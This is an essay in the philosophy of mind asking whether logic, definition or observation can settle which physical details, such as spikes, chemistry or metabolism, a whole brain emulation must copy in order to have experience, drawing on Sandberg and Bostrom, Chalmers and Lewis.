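# Can Reason Settle Which Physical Details an Emulation Needs in Order to Have Experience?

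## What a brain emulation copies, and what it would mean to settle which details matter

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular brain into another medium, usually a computer. Engineers would scan the brain, build a software model of its parts and their interactions, and run the model, which should behave essentially as the original would have. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. The proposal interests philosophers because it raises the question of whether the copy would have experiences. Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a state such as feeling pain or seeing red. Every emulation keeps some physical details of the brain and drops others, and the dropped details may matter to experience.

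The word "emulation" comes from computing. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford the year before, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results. They put the difference in mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The brain then follows two rules:

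x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model with its own states X and its own rule F simulates the brain if, from a close enough starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as the brain's f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction between simulation and emulation with a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary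 leaves out, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain state.

This definition depends on what x includes. A neuron, for example, fires electrical pulses, or spikes, at particular times. It also releases and absorbs chemicals. Some carry a signal across a synapse (the junction between two neurons), while others spread and alter the responses of many neurons. Its metabolism burns fuel to keep it alive. An emulation could track spike timing alone, spike timing and chemical signalling, or both of those and metabolism.

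Sandberg and Bostrom sort the options into eleven levels, adapted from a scheme the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 keeps everything in the previous level and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as one module, with the links typical of the species |
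| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
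| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those units sit and the inner geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the positions of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Spike timing is included from level 4, metabolism from level 6, and chemical signalling partly at level 5 and more fully at level 6. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two hoped coarser models would be enough, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

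The hope of emulating a brain without simulating every atom rests on what physicists call scale separation, which allows large-scale behaviour to be predicted without following the small scale. One can predict a laser's large-scale behaviour without following its individual atoms, but predicting a turbulent fluid requires following the small scale too. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a cut-off below which details can be ignored, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if it has none. The poll is weak evidence about where the cut-off lies. One participant, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later objected in *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the workshop report dealt almost wholly with acquiring structural data and passed over system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown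 system does. Koene thinks any answer about levels of detail depends on that problem.

Engineers are still far from copying a human brain at any of these levels. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no laboratory had by 2025 recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution; the nearest attempts covered about half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish. Wiring maps have advanced faster. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons, but add that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". Such maps, made with electron microscopes,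 show which neuron connects to which but little of the chemistry. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of fly models built on the map playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. He could support the claim about uploading by reading the code, since most of the demonstrations whose source he found skip the full loop from sensation to movement. It is less clear what in the code could show that experience is absent.

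### Two kinds of success

Sandberg and Bostrom list separate criteria of success, and the distinctions between them matter more here than the list of levels. The lower criteria concern data: a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. The next criteria concern activity and behaviour. A functional emulation shows brain activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other. A "social role-fit" emulation could do a normal human job, and in the limiting case people who knew the original could not tell its responses from the original's. A "mind emulation" has subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain would have produced, which is a different sort of criterion. (A last criterion, whether the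 copy is the same person, belongs to a different debate.) Sandberg and Bostrom do not examine social roles, subjective states or personal identity, and remark that it is not obvious how far an emulation that succeeded in behaviour would also achieve these.

Experimenters can check the behavioural criteria by recording an animal's neural activity and movements, holding back part of the recording, and measuring how closely the model predicts that part. Where the two disagree, the model lacks something, and the next experiment can look for it. Zanichelli and colleagues have this cycle in mind when they call the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question". They are surely right about activity and behaviour, and they say openly that they do not address consciousness. But the cycle depends on comparing the model with a recording of the original, and there is no such recording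 for experience. An experimenter may have a recording of the neural activity that went with a pain, and of the words and winces, but not a separate recording of the pain to compare with the copy's. A copy that fully meets the behavioural criteria will produce the same words and winces whether or not it feels anything.

This makes the results of an emulation project harder to interpret than its supporters sometimes suggest. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, a philosopher's commentary on the 2008 report, proposes to treat the success or failure of emulations as data for the philosophy of mind, and imagines a project that keeps failing to produce mental phenomena. Behavioural tests would reveal the failure if the copies fell silent or talked nonsense, but not if they behaved perfectly and felt nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom are more careful when they write that "sufficient apparent success"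 would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can have the same mental states. The word "apparent" leaves open whether an emulation that looks successful has experience.

A model's behaviour is an uncertain guide even to what happens inside it. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected a network with a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body. The worm's network received the fly's sensory signals, and the team trained a second, artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The hybrid walked like a real fly, but its makers call it biologically meaningless. In the terms above, it simulates walking without emulating either animal, so an observer could not have worked out from its realistic movement which nervous system, if any, the modellers had copied.

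### Grain, organization and sufficiency

The philosopher David Chalmers supplies most of the terms needed to ask which details matter. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organization as the abstract pattern of causal interaction among its parts. Specifying it means stating how many parts there are, how many states each part can take, and how each part's next state and the system's output depend on the earlier states and the input. The description leaves open what the parts are made of. A physical system realizes the organization when it can be divided into physical parts whose states depend on one another in that pattern. Grain is how finely the description divides the parts and their states. At a very coarse grain, a brain is two interacting hemispheres. At a finer grain, it is billions of neurons that either fire or do not, and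 at a still finer grain, each neuron also has chemical and metabolic states.

Two systems are functional isomorphs at a stated grain if they have the same organization at that grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers requires corresponding states because a sleeping twin might otherwise count as a match for someone awake. Shores uses the term more loosely, for any two "black boxes" that give the same outputs for the same inputs. That would make a perfect simulation an isomorph, and would lose the distinction between simulation and emulation.

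The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* defines one set of properties A as supervening on another set B when no two things can differ in A without also differing in B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* describes the same relation in terms of determination, where B determines A when sameness in B implies sameness in A. If experience supervenes on spike timing, then two brains with the same spike timing have the same experience, even if their chemistry differs.

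A set of details is sufficient if any system that matches the original in those details has the same experience as the original. A detail is necessary if every sufficient set includes it, or equivalently, if matching the original in everything else would not guarantee the same experience. Suppose that chemical signalling and metabolism each supply something that experience needs, and that either can stand in for the other. Then neither is necessary, but a copy that left out both would fail, and an engineer who tested the omissions one at a time would not discover this. A detail can also matter indirectly. A starved neuron fires late, so a model without metabolism may get the spike timing wrong. An engineer could fix that by adding the delays by hand, but this would leave open whether metabolism contributes to experience in any way other than through the spikes.

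One grain is finer than another if any two systems that match at the first also match at the second. If organization at the coarser grain is sufficient, a copy that matches the original at the finer grain has the same experience, because it matches at the coarser grain too. For example, if spike timing is enough, then a copy that reproduces spike timing, chemical signalling and metabolism is also enough, though the extra detail is unnecessary. It also follows that if a copy at some grain can fail, so can a copy at every coarser grain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind that arranges theories of consciousness in five levels, calls the coarsest grain that still keeps everything relevant the "critical level". This ordering suggests that anyone in doubt should copy more finely than seems necessary. However,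 it applies only to copies that really match at the finer grain, and a level 6 model with badly measured concentrations may reproduce spike timing less accurately than a good level 4 model.

A more serious limit of the policy is that every level in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, once run as software, is a level of organization, and organization by definition leaves out the material. If experience requires living chemistry itself and not just the pattern of its interactions, a computer that tracks every molecule lacks what is needed, as does one that tracks only spikes. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a hurricane with a calculator. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, however detailed the model, because a hurricane consists of moving water and the program keeps only the mathematics, whereas a simulated calculator really adds, because adding depends only on the pattern.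 The parties dispute whether experience resembles the hurricane or the calculator, so the comparison favours neither side.

For the same reason, general physicalism, the view that everything supervenes on the physical, does not help the engineer much. A computer and a brain differ physically in countless ways, so physicalism allows them to differ in experience. It supports only the claim that an exact material duplicate of the brain would share the brain's experience. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation beyond a certain resolution would also achieve the higher levels of success, "assuming some supervenience thesis". To cover subjective states in a computer, that thesis must be the strong claim that experience supervenes on organization.

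### The strength and the shape of the laws

The definitions above use the word "guarantee", which people understand in different ways. Chalmers separates two questions about the laws that connect physical systems with experience. The first is about the laws' strength. The connection may be logically or metaphysically necessary, so that experience is nothing over and above the physical process, or it may be a contingent law of nature that could have been different, like gravity. Physicalists and property dualists (who hold that experience is a further feature of the world, tied to the physical by law) disagree about this. The second question is about the laws' shape, meaning which physical properties they involve, and therefore which systems have experience and of what kind.

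Establishing physicalism would not by itself settle which details an emulation must keep. A physicalist and a property dualist may agree that spike timing suffices. They would then build the same machine and expect the same experience in it, although the physicalist thinks the connection between spike timing and experience could not have failed and the dualist thinks it could have but never does. Two physicalists, meanwhile, may disagree about whether a copy can leave out the neurotransmitters. The strength of the connection still matters for method, because if the connection holds by logic alone, a person might be able to work out which details are needed by reflection.

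### Three meanings of "underdetermined"

Philosophers and scientists often say that the physical facts underdetermine experience, but they may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that there is a logical gap, so that someone could accept a complete physical description of the emulation and deny that it has experience without contradicting himself. Underdetermination, strictly speaking, is the claim that all the evidence anyone could observe fits two or more rival theories equally well. For example, one theory holds that spike timing suffices for experience, and another that chemical signalling is needed too. If both predict that a spikes-only copy will talk exactly as the original did, nothing the copy says can show which theory is right. The strongest claim is indeterminacy, which means that there is no fact about whether the emulation has experience. Chandaria and colleagues likewise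 distinguish the question of how anyone could know whether a system is conscious from the question of whether there is a fact to know.

The three claims are not equivalent. A world where bodies fail to attract one another involves no contradiction, yet observation has established that bodies in this world do attract, so a logical gap alone does not prevent science from settling a question. Chalmers makes a similar point about systems that have the right organization but no experience. Being able to conceive of them does not show that they could exist under the actual laws of nature, just as being able to conceive of a world without relativity does not refute Einstein. There can also be a fact without enough evidence to establish it. A certain oak had a definite number of leaves a thousand years ago, and nobody will ever learn that number. However, if there is no fact about whether the copy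 has experience, then no description can logically imply that it does or that it does not, and no evidence can identify the right answer, because there is none.

### Four ways to settle a question

Deduction can settle a question when the answer follows from the description and the meanings of the words. For example, anyone with a full list of a neuron's spike times can deduce its average firing rate, and nobody who accepts the list can coherently reject the result.

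An argument from plausible premises adds a bridge principle to the description. This is a premise that links physical or functional descriptions to experiences, for instance that a change a subject could never notice leaves the subject's experience the same. The conclusion is then as credible as the bridge principle, and an opponent can avoid it by rejecting the principle and accepting the consequences. Chalmers presents his own argument that organization determines experience, which relies on imagining neurons being replaced one by one, as a plausibility argument of this kind, not a proof.

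Observation settles which details matter when competing answers predict different findings. For example, researchers can remove neuromodulation from a model of the worm and see whether it predicts neural activity less accurately. To draw a conclusion about experience from such a result, they need a reason to treat one finding rather than another as a sign of experience. Much of the disagreement about emulation is about where that reason could come from.

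People also settle questions by decision. There is no standard for how much of a brain a model must include to count as a "whole brain" model, so Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90 per cent of the neurons. Another group could choose 95 per cent without making a mistake. A legislature could likewise decide that level 5 emulations count as conscious. If there is no fact about whether they have experiences, the decision cannot be false, though it may be unwise. If there is a fact, the legislators may be wrong about it, and their vote would not change it.

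## Whether the answer follows from a physical description by logic and definition

Suppose a logician has a complete description of a working emulation, with every state it can take, the rule that leads from each state to the next, and all its inputs and outputs. Many philosophers say that she could not work out by logic alone, without further observation, whether the emulation feels pain. They are right about formal logic, though for a reason that has little to do with experience. It is much harder to decide whether they are still right if she can also use the meanings of words.

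### The words in the premises

A formally valid inference stays valid whatever its non-logical words mean. Suppose that D, the engineer's description, contains no words for experience but formally entails "the emulation is in pain". Replacing "in pain" throughout with any other phrase of the same kind, such as "not in pain", must then leave the inference valid. It also leaves D unchanged, because D does not contain the phrase. So D would entail both that the emulation is in pain and that it is not, which only an inconsistent description can do. A consistent description without words for experience therefore never formally entails that anything is, or is not, in pain.

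This result is limited, since the same proof works for every word that the premises lack. "He is an unmarried man" does not formally entail "he is a bachelor" either. English speakers make that inference because they know what "bachelor" means and in effect add a definition to the premises. So the formal result leaves open whether a definition of "pain" could let us infer from a physical description of the emulation that it is in pain.

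Moral philosophy has a similar gap. In the eighteenth century David Hume complained that writers move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Later philosophers turned the complaint into a rule that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that a simple version of this rule is false, and his argument also refutes the equally simple rule that no statement about experience follows from premises that are not about experience. From "this neuron fired at noon" it follows that either this neuron fired at noon or the emulation is in pain. If that either-or statement is about experience, we have derived a statement about experience from one about a neuron. If it is not about experience, we can add the premise that the neuron did not fire at noon, and then two premises that are not about experience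 entail that the emulation is in pain.

Prior's trick does not refute the proof about D, because the proof concerns vocabulary and does not require sorting statements into two classes. In his first inference, "in pain" could be replaced with "made of cheese" and the inference would still be valid. In his second, "in pain" already appears in a premise. The comparison with ethics is only an analogy, since a person may deny that there are any moral facts and still regard a toothache as a plain fact. Some moral philosophers also think that "good" can be defined in natural terms, so in ethics, too, the formal gap leaves open whether a definition could close it.

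### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, argues that no definition will close the gap for experience. The argument has three premises:

1. A physical description gives only the structure of things and their dynamics.
2. From structure and dynamics a person can deduce only more structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are of a different kind.

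So nobody can deduce a truth about experience from a physical description. Structure here means arrangement in space and time, and position in more abstract spaces of possible states. Dynamics means how these arrangements change. For example, physicists describe an electron's charge by the values it can take and how each value affects other things.

The first premise is hard to dispute for an emulation, because the engineer's description consists of states and a rule for moving between them, and functional organization is by definition a pattern of this sort. The premise is less certain for brains, because physics is unfinished. Chalmers replies that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and dynamics, and that a future theory would presumably do the same. He makes one serious exception, which he treats as a separate and more radical position. Perhaps physicists have captured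 what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves, and perhaps their inner nature accounts for experience. This would not help the logician, because an emulation keeps the brain's pattern but changes the material, and a description of the pattern would not show whether the new material has the required nature.

The second premise is compatible with chemistry emerging from physics, living things from chemistry, and very complex behaviour from simple rules, because what emerges in each case is again an arrangement that changes in a certain way. Representation is a more promising exception. It might follow from the engineer's description that the emulation represents a red apple, and representing a red apple might be all there is to seeing one. Chalmers thinks that this argument uses "represents" in two senses. In the first, the system represents apples if it responds to them in suitable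 ways. The description implies that it does, but leaves open whether it has a visual experience. In the second, representing an apple means having an experience as of one. Seeing then follows from representing, but the description does not imply that the emulation represents anything in this sense.

To support the third premise, Chalmers cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does learn a fact, then she could not deduce it from everything she knew about structure and dynamics. Chalmers grants that experiences have a structure of their own, in that orange looks more like red than like green, but he says it is a structure of felt similarities. A physical description might contain a matching pattern,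 yet a person can know that three states of a system stand in that pattern without knowing that any of them feels like anything.

The argument thus depends on a claim about concepts. Chalmers says a deduction from one subject to another needs a "conceptual hook". Biologists can deduce from physics that something is alive because the concept of life concerns growth, metabolism and reproduction, which are things a system does. He finds no such hook in the concept of experience.

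In *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, Roelofs describes a technical fault that Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers found in the argument. Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but elsewhere he defines spatial and temporal properties by their role in causing experiences of space and time. Under that definition, some structural truths trivially imply truths about experience, so his premise is false as worded. Roelofs thinks a small, well-motivated change to the premise avoids the problem. Even without that change, the objection would help little with emulation, because a definition that links distance to spatial experience might show that somebody has such experiences, but not whether a particular computer does.

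### The need for a bridge principle

If the three premises are true, anyone who wants to deduce that an emulation feels pain has to add something to the description. The reasoning will look like this:

- The emulation has organization O.
- Whatever has organization O feels pain.
- So the emulation feels pain.

The middle line is a bridge principle. The conclusion follows from the two lines above it by formal logic, but logic gives no reason to believe the middle line. Philosophers disagree mainly about what kind of truth it could be. Some hold that it is true by definition. Many physicalists hold that scientists would have to discover it, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Property dualists take it to be a basic law of nature, alongside the laws of physics. Some followers of W. V. Quine reject any sharp line between truths by definition and discovered truths. Chalmers points out that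 they still have to say whether anything is left to explain once the functions are explained. None of these positions by itself determines what O is.

Some philosophers suspect that the answer follows from the emulation's physical description, as a very hard theorem follows from axioms, but that no one can deduce it yet. Thomas Nagel compared present thinkers with the early Greeks, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. Chalmers replies that if the description contains only structure and dynamics, and the concept of experience is not a concept of either, then no deduction, however clever, can get from one to the other. Anyone who expects a proof must therefore deny one of those two claims. Deflationists deny the second, and they have the most developed account of how the proof would go.

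### Lewis's method of definition

*The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block, 2002) uses "deflationism" for the view that we can, by reasoning alone, analyse experience in other terms, such as function, thought or representation, or at least state a sufficient condition for it in those terms. A deflationist agrees that deducing experience from a physical description requires a bridge principle, but thinks the meaning of a word like "pain" provides it.

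In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), the materialist David Lewis gives one reason to look for such a definition. He compares the mind to a picture made of tiny dots, each light or dark. The picture's larger features, such as its symmetry, depend entirely on the dots. A million dots can form 2 to the power of a million pictures. Each feature divides those pictures into the ones that have it and the ones that lack it, so the number of features is 2 raised to the number of pictures. The physical world has vastly more. Someone who knows every physical fact about an emulation, and knows that its mental life, if any, depends on those facts, would still have to say which feature is pain. Lewis sees no way to do this without analysing what "pain" means.

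His method of analysis appears in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972). A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, so X means only whoever did what X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum. This identity follows from the story and what they have learnt, rather than being adopted for convenience.

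Lewis proposes that names of mental states work in the same way, with everyday beliefs about the mind as the story. The following toy theory has three sentences:

1. Damage to the body causes pain.
2. Pain causes distress.
3. Distress causes groaning.

The words to define are "pain" and "distress", and the rest of the vocabulary is already understood. Join the sentences with "and", and put variables in place of the two words: damage to the body causes x, x causes y, and y causes groaning. Call this formula T[x, y]. To say that there are states x and y that satisfy it is to state what logicians call the theory's Ramsey sentence, which has the content of the theory without its special words. The definition adds that only one pair of states fits:

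(pain, distress) = the one pair (x, y) such that T[x, y].

Pain is the first member of that pair. The theory uses distress to explain pain, but the definition is not circular, because it gives the meaning of both words at once in terms of damage, groaning and causation.

Suppose physiologists find that in humans, damage causes firing in one group of neurons, A. Firing in A causes firing in another group, B, and firing in B causes groaning. If no other pair of states fits, then pain is firing in A. This identity follows by logic from the definition, which gives the role, and the physiologists' finding about what fills it. Lewis thinks a link between brain and mind could be deduced in this way, without an extra assumption.

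In practice another pair would fit the toy theory, because signals in the spinal cord also come between damage and groaning and could take the place of A. The real theory would have to be much longer. Lewis wants to collect everything that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another, along with other commonplaces such as "toothache is a kind of pain". He requires only that most of them be true, so that a few mistakes will not leave "pain" without a meaning. If two sets of states still fit equally well, he says in 1972 that the word names nothing. By 1994 he thought it might be better to say that its reference is indeterminate.

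He offers the account as a working hypothesis about meaning, which he has not tested. Nobody ever introduced "pain" as a term in a theory, and he calls the story that somebody did a useful myth. His one piece of evidence is that commonplaces about the mind seem true by definition, which would explain why so many philosophers found behaviourism (the analysis of mental states as dispositions to behave) at least plausible.

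### Roles, occupants and populations

Lewis's definition allows two readings of "pain". The word may name the state that fills the role, which in humans is firing in A, or the property of having some state that fills the role. Block illustrates the difference with sleeping pills. A pill has "dormitivity" if it has some property that causes sleep, such as being a barbiturate, so two chemically different pills can both have dormitivity.

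The readings can give different answers about whether an emulation is in pain. Suppose that an emulation controls a robot body with damage sensors and a loudspeaker, and that voltage patterns in its chips connect the sensors to the loudspeaker, playing the same role as firing in A and B in the human original. On the role reading, the emulation is in pain when its sensors register damage, but if "pain" names firing in A, it is not in pain, because it has no neurons.

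Lewis prefers to let the word "pain" name the state that fills the role, but he allows that different states may fill it in different creatures. Even currents on a silicon chip or an assemblage of beer cans, he says, might in principle have filled it. "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" explains why, using two imaginary characters. When the Martian is hurt, he behaves as people do, but the state responsible is the inflation of cavities in his feet. The madman has the same neural state that people have when they are in pain, but in him it leads to finger-snapping and thoughts about mathematics, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis wants to say that both are in pain, so he defines pain for a population as the state that typically fills the role in that population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that fills the role in most humans, and the Martian because he is in the state that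 fills it in most Martians.

The table applies the three definitions to these characters and to emulations of an ordinary person and of the madman.

| Subject | Pain is having some state that fills the role | Pain is what fills the role in humans | Pain is what fills the role in the subject's own population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | In pain | In pain | In pain |
| Madman | Not in pain | In pain | In pain |
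| Martian | In pain | Not in pain | In pain |
| Emulation of an ordinary human | In pain | Not in pain | In pain, if it belongs with other emulations |
| Emulation of the madman | Not in pain | Not in pain | Depends on which other emulations exist |

The last row is awkward for Lewis, because whether the madman's emulation feels pain would depend on who else has been emulated. The emulation reproduces the pattern of the madman's brain, including the finger-snapping it causes. If there are many emulations of ordinary people, and the same pattern of voltages makes them groan, then the madman's emulation is in the state that is pain for emulations. If it is the only emulation, no state typically fills the role of pain in its population, so it feels no pain.

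Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, discusses Lewis's four criteria for choosing the population relative to which a state counts as pain. The population should preferably be our own, since the word "pain" is ours. It should also include the subject, not be one in which the subject is exceptional, and be a natural kind, such as a species. The title refers to the unwelcome consequence that a change in the rest of a population could end someone's pain without any change in the sufferer. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that this dependence on other people is counterintuitive but keeps the view. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, argues that the criteria conflict, and one of his cases is an artificially intelligent robot. The same conflict arises for an emulation. By the first criterion, the relevant population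 is human and the emulation's voltages are not pain. By the second and third, the population is probably emulations, in which case the voltages are pain. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper, goes further, arguing that Lewis's reliance on what is normal in a population would let an interpreter count anyone as being in pain or in pleasure. The draft does not treat this as a reason to abandon the functional approach altogether.

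A deflationist can avoid most of these troubles by adopting the role reading and denying that the madman is in pain. That denial is a drawback, but perhaps an acceptable one, since few people have firm opinions about a creature so unlike anyone they have met. The role reading would also give the engineer a definite answer, namely that a copy of an ordinary person feels whatever the original would have felt, as long as the copy preserves the roles.

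### Whether a definition leaves something out

Many readers will object that a definition in terms of causes and effects leaves out how pain feels. On the last page of "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", reprinted with its *Postscript* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis replies that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels. He compares leaving out the feeling to considering whether a number is composite while ignoring its factors. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already accept that causes and effects settle whether a state is pain.

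Lewis's answer to the story of Mary is more informative. He denies that she gains information when she sees red. He says that someone who tastes Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, for the first time gains the ability to recognize the taste, imagine it, and predict whether she would want a second helping. He also describes a device that stores information and can make a template of any pattern it has been exposed to. If it has only a full description of a new pattern, it lacks the template, and so lacks an ability, but it lacks no fact about the pattern. Mary, too, might have lacked only an ability. The analogy shows that a complete description could leave someone unable to do something, but it does not show that this is all Mary lacked. To most people, she also seems to learn something about the experiences others had been having all along.

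Daniel Dennett argues more directly that there is no further fact about experience. He compares the belief in one with vitalism, the view that living things contain something beyond their mechanisms. A vitalist might have said that biologists who had explained growth, reproduction and repair had not yet explained life itself, and biologists would now think him confused. Dennett thinks that someone who had explained how an emulation tells colours apart, remembers an injury and talks about its feelings would likewise have nothing left to explain. Chalmers replies that the comparison gets the history wrong. Vitalists mostly agreed that functions such as growth and reproduction were what needed explaining, but doubted that mechanisms could produce them. Hardly any of them thought that life was something more than these functions, whereas experience does seem to be something more. This is a good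 reply to the analogy, but deflationists have a better argument, based on why people believe in such experience. Suppose that scientists could trace all the causes of people's belief that they have experiences over and above their functions. If the explanation never refers to such experiences, deflationists argue, there is no reason to suppose that the belief is true. Chalmers concedes that this might remove one person's reason for attributing extra facts to others, but he thinks that each person would still have a reason from his or her own case. Dennett would deny that this reason is as good as it seems.

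Another objection concerns what people can conceive. When a statement is true by definition, its denial is a contradiction, so nobody can coherently describe a married bachelor. Yet many philosophers find no contradiction in the idea of a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. Chalmers argues from zombies that materialism is false, but an opponent of deflationism needs neither that step nor zombies. The objection works if someone can coherently describe a computer that has the organization of a brain and feels nothing. This is easier to describe than a zombie because the computer is made of different material from the brain.

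A deflationist can reply that contradictions are sometimes well hidden. A pupil may think she can conceive of a largest prime number until she learns Euclid's proof that there is none. Lewis can add that people follow the rules of everyday psychology, like those of grammar, without being able to state them, so they may easily misjudge what the rules allow. These points explain how a contradiction in the idea of an unfeeling emulation could go unnoticed, but they do not show that there is one, and this debate has no counterpart to Euclid's proof. Chalmers also complains, with some justification, that many arguments for deflationism depend at a crucial point on the assumption that only behaviour and function need explaining.

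Chalmers (1996) admits in *The Conscious Mind* that his own side relies on intuition too. He says he cannot prove that there is anything further to explain, and that beyond a certain point each side can only insist on its view. In his informal surveys, people who thought there was a further problem outnumbered the rest by two or three to one. Such a poll could not show that deflationism is false, but it does count somewhat against Lewis, who claims that the defining commonplaces are common knowledge. Most of those polled seem not to use the word "experience" as his definition requires.

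### How fine the role must be

Even if Lewis is right about meaning, his definition probably would not tell an engineer which details to copy. People knew what pain was long before anyone had heard of neurons, and their commonplaces about it concern injuries, wishes, groans and thoughts, not spike timing or neurotransmitters. Block uses the term "superficial functional isomorph" for a creature that matches a human being only in the causal relations known to common sense. Such a creature need not be an emulation. It might be a program of the coarsest kind in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, which works with high-level information and has no parts that correspond to neurons. If the commonplaces give a sufficient condition for pain, such a program would feel pain, and so would every finer copy with the same roles. Chemical signalling and metabolism would then matter only so far as the roles depend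 on them. An engineer could test that dependence by experiment, and the claim by Zanichelli and colleagues that the choice of variables is an empirical matter would hold for experience as well as for behaviour.

Many people will think this settles the question too easily. A deflationist can ask for a richer role that includes fine-grained capacities for monitoring and reporting one's own states. Chalmers notes that a deflationist explanation of the functions may well involve much neurobiological detail. But if common sense does not specify the detail, someone has to choose it. Lewis expects some indecision of this kind. He thinks a word can refer to an imperfect candidate that comes near enough to filling the role, and that usage sometimes leaves open how near is near enough. For a rough copy whose states fill most of the roles associated with pain, the meaning of "pain" would then not determine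 whether the copy is in pain, and further reflection on the word would not change that.

Letting scientists define pain raises an even greater difficulty. A mature psychology or neuroscience could specify the role of pain, including whatever timing and chemistry turn out to matter. Block calls this view psychofunctionalism and classes it with phenomenal realism, because the bridge principle would then be a scientific discovery rather than an analysis of an everyday word. An everyday definition is therefore likely to be too coarse to decide between levels of detail, and a logician could not find a fine enough definition by reflection.

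### Whether water is any different

Physicalists who reject deflationism accept that nobody can deduce experience from physics by reflection alone, but they deny that this shows anything strange about experience. People also had to discover that water is H2O. These physicalists argue that if that identity does not follow from physics by reflection alone, nobody should be troubled that an identity between pain and a brain state does not follow either.

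Chalmers thinks that a complete physical description does imply that water is H2O. The description would show that H2O makes up the clear liquid that fills lakes and falls as rain, and anyone who understands the word "water" knows that it applies to whatever makes up that liquid in our surroundings. A perfect reasoner could therefore reach the conclusion without further observation, which chemists needed only because they lacked the complete description. In 1999, Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker objected to the step that relies on the meaning of "water". They argued that there is usually no analysis of such a word in microphysical terms, or in any other terms from which the conclusion would follow a priori. Chalmers and Frank Jackson replied in 2001 that a deduction does not require an explicit definition. People who cannot define "knowledge", for example, can usually judge from a full description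 of a case whether someone in it knows something, and understanding "water" may consist in a similar ability to apply the word to fully described cases.

Lewis makes a similar argument about boiling. If the mind were irreducible because mental truths do not follow a priori from physics, he says, boiling would be irreducible too, which is absurd. He adds that truths about boiling do follow a priori once the premises include the physical facts that determine which process the word "boiling" refers to.

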